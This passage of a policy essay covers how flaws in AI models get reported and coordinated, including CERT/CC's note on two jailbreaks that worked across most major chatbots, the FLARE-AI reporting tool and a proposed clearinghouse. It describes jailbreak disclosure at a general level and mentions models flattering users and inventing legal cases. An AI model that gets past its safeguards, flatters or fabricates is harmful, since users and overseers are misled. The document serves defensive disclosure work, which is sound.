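A much bigger contest in spring 2025 went back to counting individual successes. Gray Swan (2025), the company that ran it with the UK's AI Security Institute, reported 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models misbehave, of which 62,000 succeeded. This success rate of about 3.4% doesn't show how often the models fail in ordinary conversations, because the participants were trying to break them. Comparing it with the rate from another contest would also be risky. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons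 of attack success rates rest on poor measurements or compare things that aren't alike.

### Flaws without an attacker

McGregor and colleagues mention two incidents in which lawyers submitted court briefs citing cases that a language model had invented. Nobody had attacked the model, but the lawyers, their clients and the courts were all harmed. If someone had discovered beforehand how readily the model invented cases, an embargo on that finding would only have kept lawyers from learning that they needed to check its citations.

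The same is true of much bias and flattery. Suppose a tester writes 200 business plans, each with a serious mistake, and shows each plan to a chatbot twice, once as her own work and once as a stranger's. The chatbot points out the mistake in 60% of the plans when she says a stranger wrote them, but in only 35% when she says she did. Anyone who reads about this can get a more honest opinion that same day by pretending that a stranger wrote the plan, without waiting for the developer to retrain the model. It is hard to see what a criminal would gain from the news.

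Delaying publication may also cost customers a measurable amount of money. If the retailer offers 500 customers a day $6 too little because of their names, those customers lose $42,000 during a two-week embargo and $270,000 during a 90-day one. Publication won't prevent all of these losses, since many customers will never hear about the flaw, but an embargo reduces them only if the retailer uses the time to fix it.

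There are still good reasons to tell the developer first. Cattell and colleagues think that users and members of an affected group need to know about bias so they can adapt, but that the vendor deserves a chance to correct it. The vendor may also find a mistake in the report. At DEF CON, a participant who went straight to a journalist might have blamed OLMo for a setting that only the organizers could see. A false report can also harm people by leading them to stop using a system that treats them fairly.

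A sensible compromise would be to give the developer a short, fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to check the evidence and reply, much as journalists do when they ask a company for comment. A fix in that time would be welcome, but publication shouldn't depend on it. The finder's report can include the developer's reply and the exact dates of the test.

Some false answers do help attackers, however. If a coding assistant often recommends a software package that doesn't exist, a criminal can publish malware under that name and wait for programmers to install it. Somebody has to register the name or block the recommendation before the finding becomes public. Whether an embargo makes sense therefore depends on what people could do with the information, rather than on a label such as "hallucination" or "bias".

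The DEF CON trial offers little evidence on any of this. The organizers intended to publish all the data soon afterwards, so they didn't test an embargo, and McGregor and colleagues leave open what developers should disclose and when. The event also attracted few reports of the kind that most vendors' policies don't cover. The organizers wrote beforehand that they knew of nobody who had tried paying bounties for bias reports (although Cattell and colleagues list a Twitter program on image cropping as one), but the vast majority of submissions were about the content filter, as one would expect from hackers.

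### Escaping a flaw by promising less

The response to Shea-Blymyer's report shows a weakness in using the developer's stated intent as the standard. The institute changed the model card to disclaim legal advice, but McGregor and colleagues don't report any change to the model used at the event, so it may have kept summarizing nonexistent bills. A developer could respond to every report this way, and fewer of the model's behaviors would count as flaws even though the model hadn't changed.

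McGregor and colleagues claim that the new wording "substantially reduces the likelihood" that responsible users will repeat the lawyers' mistakes, but they offer no measurements to support this. The wording does not protect a lawyer who never opens the model card, and careful lawyers were presumably already checking their citations.

A developer could also avoid most reports by writing a vague model card, because it is hard to show that a model falls short of its card when the card promises almost nothing. Cattell and colleagues considered the card for an early Mistral model too sparse for their process, since it described a basic model for others to build on.

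Publicity limits this to some extent, since the retailer is very unlikely to admit that its chatbot may offer smaller refunds to customers with foreign-sounding names. But it might readily state that "offers may vary", which would not inform customers of the problem. A disclaimer should therefore count as disclosure only if it describes the problem specifically enough for users to act on it.

The "common use" clause proposed by Cattell and colleagues is a partial answer. If enough people use a model for some purpose, the developer has to accept flaw reports about that use even if it never intended it. With a threshold of 5% of users, for example, a developer could not refuse reports about legal advice if 8% of users asked for it. But companies would at first set their own thresholds, and they are usually the only ones who know how people use their models. A threshold could also exclude rare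 but dangerous uses. If only one user in 200 asks about drug doses, a wrong answer may still kill someone. The proposal lets the independent panel recommend publishing a serious flaw that is outside the stated scope, which seems more useful than the threshold in a case like this.

McGregor and colleagues suggest listing both forbidden and permitted uses, so that users don't assume that anything a developer hasn't mentioned is safe. They also advise developers who can't judge reports about a certain use to prohibit it and train the system to refuse. The refusal training is important because a developer that disclaims legal advice and also states that its model will refuse to give it makes a new claim that outsiders can test. If the model still describes the AI Sanitation Bill, the next finder can report that as a flaw.

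Even an honest and detailed model card is an agreement between a developer and its users, but a model also affects many other people. A job applicant whom a screening program rejects because of her name has never seen the card and can't choose another program, so it makes no difference to her if the card disclaims equal treatment. A disclosure policy should accept reports of serious harm to people like her even when the model behaves as its card describes.

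## FLARE-AI and flaws shared by several developers

The hackers at DEF CON all tested the same model, and its developer's staff were there to read their reports. Outside such an event, a person may get the same bad answer from several companies' models and then has to work out whom to tell. FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is an open-source tool meant to send one report to every organization that needs it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released it as a demo on July 1 and introduced it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

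### Why one flaw can affect many models

The simplest reason several developers can share a flaw is that many products use the same model. If a developer rents its model to 50 retailers for their chatbots, all 50 chatbots may have the model's flaws. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI*, the paper behind the tool, that flaws can also pass from one model to another when a company trains an existing model further, or when developers share training data.

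Models that companies build separately can also have the same flaws, because the companies train them on much of the same public text and use similar methods to teach them what to refuse. A prompt that gets past one model's safeguards therefore has a fair chance of working on another.

A finder who reports a shared flaw to only one developer leaves the other developers' users exposed. If the flaw is a jailbreak, fixing one model may achieve very little, because a criminal needs only one model that still answers. Suppose a jailbreak works on eight models, and each developer, once told, independently has a 90% chance of blocking it within a month. The chance that all eight block it is 0.9^8, or about 43%, if the finder tells every developer, and close to zero if the finder tells only one. When a flaw causes false or biased answers, however, each developer's fix helps its own customers whatever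 the others do.

### Two jailbreaks that worked on most major chatbots

CERT/CC's note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, published on April 25, 2025, describes two jailbreaks that worked across services with almost no rewording. Two different people reported them. The first worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's service. The second worked on all of these except Meta AI.

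| Company | Date CERT/CC told it | Days until publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Yes, dated March 27 |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | None |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | None |
| X (Grok) | April 8 | 17 | None |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Not listed | Unknown | None |

The first five companies had slightly more than CERT/CC's customary 45 days' notice, but X had only 17 days. Although CERT/CC is an experienced coordinator, it notified the last company 33 days after the first. The note contains no explanation for the later dates or for Microsoft's absence from the list of notified companies.

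DeepSeek replied that the model had invented the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example the company received, so no information had leaked. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The note's vendor list accordingly marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although the main text includes DeepSeek among the affected services. DeepSeek disputed that a jailbreak was the kind of problem CERT/CC was asking about, without denying that this one worked. The form offers only "affected", "not affected" and "unknown", so it has no option for that answer.

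The note also reports that various vendors sent statements and changed their services to stop the jailbreaks, but it includes only DeepSeek's statement. The others may have replied privately. A customer still can't tell from the note which services changed, when, or how well the changes worked.

CERT/CC published a general description of both methods, along with the affected services, the likely harm and the names of the two finders. It left out complete prompts, model versions and CVE identifiers, though an experienced jailbreaker could probably recreate the methods from the description. It considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought that their effect on so many services increased the risk. A developer that looks only at its own model would miss this added risk.

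### What CERT/CC has learned about AI reports

CERT/CC is part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The university announced a sister team for AI in November 2023, in *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. The team focuses on AI systems that defense and national security organizations use. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, it handles ordinary software vulnerabilities, weaknesses in machine learning that attackers can exploit, and flaws that allow combined attacks on software and AI.

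Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the team, thinks many AI flaws have gone unreported because no formal route existed. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, she says that people who report a flaw often tell only one vendor, because "they're not looking across all the vendors" and the companies that build on their models. A coordinator can test the finder's example on other systems. This should be easier for AI than for some other technology because, as CERT/CC notes in its disclosure guide, AI systems often have a fairly standardized interface to the whole system.

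Coordinators also want to know whether a finder has already published a flaw or is about to, since this affects how urgently they must act. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include this question. During the design of FLARE-AI, coordinators recommended also asking whether the finder had already told anyone else. Without that information, two coordinators may contact the same eight companies and give them different deadlines.

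CERT/CC developed Vultron, a formal model for disclosures that involve several parties. It tracks separately whether each vendor knows about a vulnerability, has a fix ready and has deployed it, along with facts that affect every vendor at once, such as whether the public knows. The hard part for a jailbreak is deciding when a vendor has a fix. If four companies block the reported wording and a fifth trains a filter on hundreds of variations, all five might tell the coordinator that they are finished.

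### The 2025 proposal for standard reports and a coordination center

In 2025, Longpre and 33 co-authors, including McIlvenny, published a position paper that grew out of a workshop on outside testing of AI. They asked for standard reports that any recipient could use, disclosure programs at AI developers that include the safe harbor already described, and shared infrastructure for passing reports on.

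The infrastructure would include a disclosure coordination center for AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) repeats the proposal and explains how the center could use tags. Each report would carry tags for the affected models and the kind of harm, and organizations would subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta, for instance, might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency to "Impacts: Cybersecurity".

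This way, finders wouldn't need to know who handles what at every company. But a finder who has tested one model will probably tag only that one, and the center would then send the report to a single developer, as the finder would have done. Somebody would have to test the flaw on other models and add the missing tags. The center would also have to vet its subscribers, or a criminal could sign up for "Impacts: Cybersecurity" and receive new jailbreaks by email.

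### What finders face today

The 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared belong to AI developers, security organizations and public databases of AI failures. Only three allow anonymous reports, and nine provide some way to make a reported issue public. Their forms have between 7 and 53 fields. The table shows six of these systems and FLARE-AI.

| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports? |
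|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

A finder who wants to inform OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database has to complete at least 37 fields, many of which cover the same information in different ways. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting to a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

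Even a long form can miss details that developers need. Claude, for example, comes in several model families, versions and modes, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told the researchers that to find a fault, they needed to know the model's family, version and mode and how the person reached it, but most forms have a specific field only for the model's name.

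Eight of the 12 systems have procedures for sharing reports or coordinating with other organizations, including Anthropic's and Google's systems and OpenAI's security form. The survey didn't measure how often anyone used these procedures, and the researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The survey is slightly out of date because the researchers last looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, before OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic opened its program for cyber jailbreaks.

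### How FLARE-AI turns answers into a report

Between June and August 2025, the researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including nine people from AI developers, four from coordination bodies and 14 from universities. Most of the organizations were in North America or Europe. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found. These testers wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail.

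As a result, the designers renamed the form's "Policy violations" heading to "Potential policy violations", because the original sounded as if the reporter had committed one. They also split severity into harm to an individual and harm to society, because flattery from a chatbot may hardly matter to one person but do a lot of damage across millions of conversations.

FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw and starts with three yes-or-no questions:

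- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

Anyone who answers yes to the last question is directed to the proper authorities instead of continuing with the ordinary report. The first two answers determine which questions come next and which of four types the report falls under. If harm has already occurred, the report is apparently classed as a security incident when someone could misuse the flaw and as a real-world incident otherwise. If no harm has occurred yet, it is classed as a vulnerability or a hazard (a condition that may lead to an incident).

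The paper lists six required items: a reporter identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. The reporter identifier is puzzling, because contact details are optional and the tool is supposed to work without identifying anyone. Presumably a random code is enough. Everything else is optional, including the steps to reproduce the flaw. Triage staff will want those steps, but leaving them optional makes an ordinary user more likely to finish the form.

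The tool then produces a file in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information so that programs can read it. A second version, JSON-LD, also links these pieces. For example, it can connect a model's name to its version and its developer's website, so the recipient's software can identify the exact product. FLARE-AI can also convert reports for systems with different forms, such as CERT/CC's.

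Finally, the tool suggests recipients, automatically listing the developers of any model named in the report, along with coordinators and databases that fit the type of flaw. The reporter can change the list or download the file without sending it to anyone. The plan is for some recipients to get reports directly through their own software and others by email. The tool doesn't prepare reports for specific regulators, so a company can't assume that receiving or forwarding a FLARE-AI report satisfies a legal duty to report an incident.

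### A sample report on wrong medicine doses

The paper's sample report concerns the theft of part of an OpenAI model, which is a security flaw. A flaw that involves no attacker is a harder test of the design.

Suppose Leena, a pharmacist, notices that an AI assistant has given a parent the adult dose of a fever medicine for a small child. The parent had asked in Tagalog. Leena writes 40 questions about children's doses and puts each one to three companies' assistants, in English and in Tagalog. She could complete the report like this:

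| Item | Required? | Leena's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm already caused? | Opening question | No, the parent checked with her first |
| Useful to someone with bad intent? | Opening question | No |
| Child sexual abuse material? | Opening question | No |
| Reporter | Yes, but contact details are optional | Her work email address |
| Systems | Yes | Assistants A, B and C, free phone apps, with version numbers where shown |
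| Time | Yes | October 12, 2026, 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. |
| Type of flaw | Yes | Misinformation |
| Description | Yes | In Tagalog, the assistants often give an adult dose for a child. They should give the dose on the package leaflet |
| Impact | Yes | Physical harm |
| How often | No | Tagalog: A 9, B 7 and C 11 wrong answers out of 40. English: A 1, B 1 and C 0 |
| People affected | No | Children whose parents ask in Tagalog |
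| Evidence | No | All 240 conversations and the leaflet |
| Plans to publish | No | Yes, in two weeks |

The most useful information is in the optional part. From the required items alone, a developer would learn that its assistant sometimes gets doses wrong in Tagalog, and might dismiss this as an ordinary mistake. The counts show that the problem is much worse in one language, and the three developers can see that they share it. One of them may already have a remedy the others could copy, such as checking every dose against a medicines database.

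The routing rules in the paper would send Leena's report to the three developers, because she named their assistants. The rules send security vulnerabilities to CERT/CC and cases of actual harm to incident databases, and her report is neither. She could also send it to a database that accepts hazards, but its operators would only record the problem, not test a fourth assistant or persuade the three companies to agree on a date. CERT/CC might also decline to do that work, because a wrong answer to an honest question doesn't fit any category that McIlvenny's team handles.

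So FLARE-AI gives Leena a better form and a list of addresses, but she would still have to do most of the coordination herself. That is tolerable for this flaw, because she can give all three developers the same two weeks and then publish, and if one of them tells the press early, parents will benefit.

### What remains untested

When FLARE-AI launched, it delivered reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download. Several organizations have promised to connect their systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but that doesn't commit them to answering reports sent through FLARE-AI. A month after the launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the project as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to take part.

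One of the connections goes to CERT/CC. The university said reports would enter VINCE, where CERT/CC's staff would review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. The staff could also issue CVE identifiers and public notes. CISA has since replaced VINCE with a new system, and the connection has to work with that system for FLARE-AI's reports to keep reaching a coordinator this way.

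Nobody has shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage or faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues list the first two, along with better coordination, as questions for future research. The sessions with security researchers mainly revealed confusing terms and missing options. These findings helped improve the form, but they can't show how recipients will handle the reports.

A first test of FLARE-AI could measure the time between telling the first affected developer and telling the last, which was at least 33 days in the case described in CERT/CC's note. If FLARE-AI cut that to one day, the last developer told would have an extra month to work on a fix. Checking whether that developer used the month would require developers to disclose when they changed their safeguards.

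### A clearinghouse or an agreement between developers

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to do the work that FLARE-AI leaves to the finder. Their clearinghouse would accept reports year-round and work with outside specialists to grade them by a common standard. It would tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long repairs took.

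The Frontier Model Forum's agreement, under which its members can share jailbreaks and countermeasures, requires no new institution.

| | FLARE-AI | Proposed clearinghouse | Forum agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can send information | Anyone | Users and researchers who pass an identity check | Member companies |
| What it covers | Any AI flaw or incident | Mainly jailbreaks | Jailbreaks and countermeasures |
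| Who chooses the recipients | The finder, with suggestions | The clearinghouse | The members |
| Role in publication | None; the finder decides | Helps the finder publish after the embargo | None for the finder |
| Status | Demo since July 2026 | Proposal | In place, extent of use unclear |

The agreement is a useful addition to public reporting because the Forum's members can probably exchange a dangerous prompt faster and more discreetly than anyone else. They already have staff who can understand it and models to test it on. But the agreement is a poor substitute for public reporting, because it doesn't help a developer outside the Forum and a finder can't know whether the first company passed her report on. A company may also be reluctant to tell its rivals how someone broke its safeguards.

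The clearinghouse comes closest to what CERT/CC does for software, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have it check the identity of everyone who submits a report and apply an NDA, though a narrower one than the companies use now. An identity check makes sense before giving somebody access to a collection of jailbreaks, but less sense before accepting a report, because the finder already has the jailbreak and turning her away leaves the developers uninformed. The clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports and require identification only for payment or access.

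It might also have to work alongside a government body. The university says recent federal initiatives call for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, and that FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could be part of that effort. If the clearinghouse covers only security, flaws like Leena's will still have no coordinator.

### Leaks and too many reports

Telling more people about a jailbreak makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a hypothetical 2% chance of leaking it during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is 15% with eight recipients (1 − 0.98^8) and 33% with 20. Sending a full jailbreak to every developer, agency and database on a list would therefore be careless. A summary would be enough for databases and most agencies until the embargo ends.

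A central collection of reports would be a more attractive target than any single email. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that their clearinghouse could host shared sets of jailbreaks for training filters, and a thief who copied them would get working attacks on many models at once. Longpre and colleagues recognize this risk and emphasize that FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally. But their paper's appendix describes ways for recipients to search reports, download them in bulk and update their status, which would require somebody to store them. It would probably be safest for the coordinator to keep a short record of who knows what, and for the developers to hold the prompts.

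The other danger is that recipients will get more reports than they can handle. In July 2026, more than 700 people registered for a forum on how AI tools are increasing the number of reported software vulnerabilities, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). A tool that sends each report to many recipients makes all of them review the bad ones. If 1,000 worthless reports each go to ten organizations, and each organization needs 15 minutes to reject one, the organizations waste a total of 2,500 hours. A coordinator that reviewed the reports first could reject them in 250 hours.

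Security researchers who tried FLARE-AI had a similar worry about near-duplicate reports, whose prompts differ by only a few words. They suggested software that compares the meaning of reports. This would help group them, but a person should check the groups, since two prompts that look alike may exploit different weaknesses. For flaws that aren't urgent, FLARE-AI would do better to send reports to one coordinator before everyone else.

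### Whether liability makes developers ignore reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some developers stay silent because they fear being sued. They quote a warning by legal scholars that a company's record of its model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A company that never acknowledges a jailbreak report creates less of a record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, as evidence that developers care about liability. OpenAI retreated from that position after public criticism.

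This shows that at least one developer wanted less liability, but not that any developer ignored a report for that reason. An overworked safety team or a badly monitored inbox would also leave reports unanswered, and the critics themselves say only that liability may explain the lack of response.

Ignoring reports is also legally risky, especially when a finder has told several developers at once. If seven companies block a jailbreak within a month and the eighth does nothing, a victim's lawyer can cite the other seven as proof that a fix was possible. CERT/CC's public note already includes a list of companies, the dates it notified them and the words "We have not received a statement from the vendor."

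The same publicity might lead a cautious lawyer to keep the company out of a voluntary system. A law could reduce the lawyer's concern by stating that acknowledging or sharing a report isn't an admission of fault. It shouldn't excuse a company that knew about a dangerous flaw and didn't fix it, because that would remove one of the best reasons to fix it.

### Who would pay for coordination

FLARE-AI is cheap to run as long as it only produces files and sends them on. Hiring people who can judge the reports would cost much more. A clearinghouse that received 5,000 reports a year and spent two hours on each would need about six full-time reviewers, plus biologists and other specialists for the most dangerous cases. The largest AI developers could easily afford this, but it would be a large expense for a university or a charity.

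Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers fund the bounties. If developers also paid the reviewers who grade their safeguards, they could threaten to leave after a year of poor grades. Fixing their contributions for several years, regardless of the grades, would reduce that pressure. Governments could pay instead, as CISA did when it sponsored CERT/CC's note on the two jailbreaks. But a government can later withdraw its funding, or may want early access to the jailbreaks for its own purposes.

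A clearinghouse also couldn't reasonably refuse to warn a developer that hadn't paid, because anyone with the jailbreak could still use it on the unrepaired model, including people who wanted to harm the paying developers' customers. Each developer would therefore get the warnings whether or not it paid, and would have some reason to let the others pay. A compulsory fee for the largest developers would solve this, but it would need a law.
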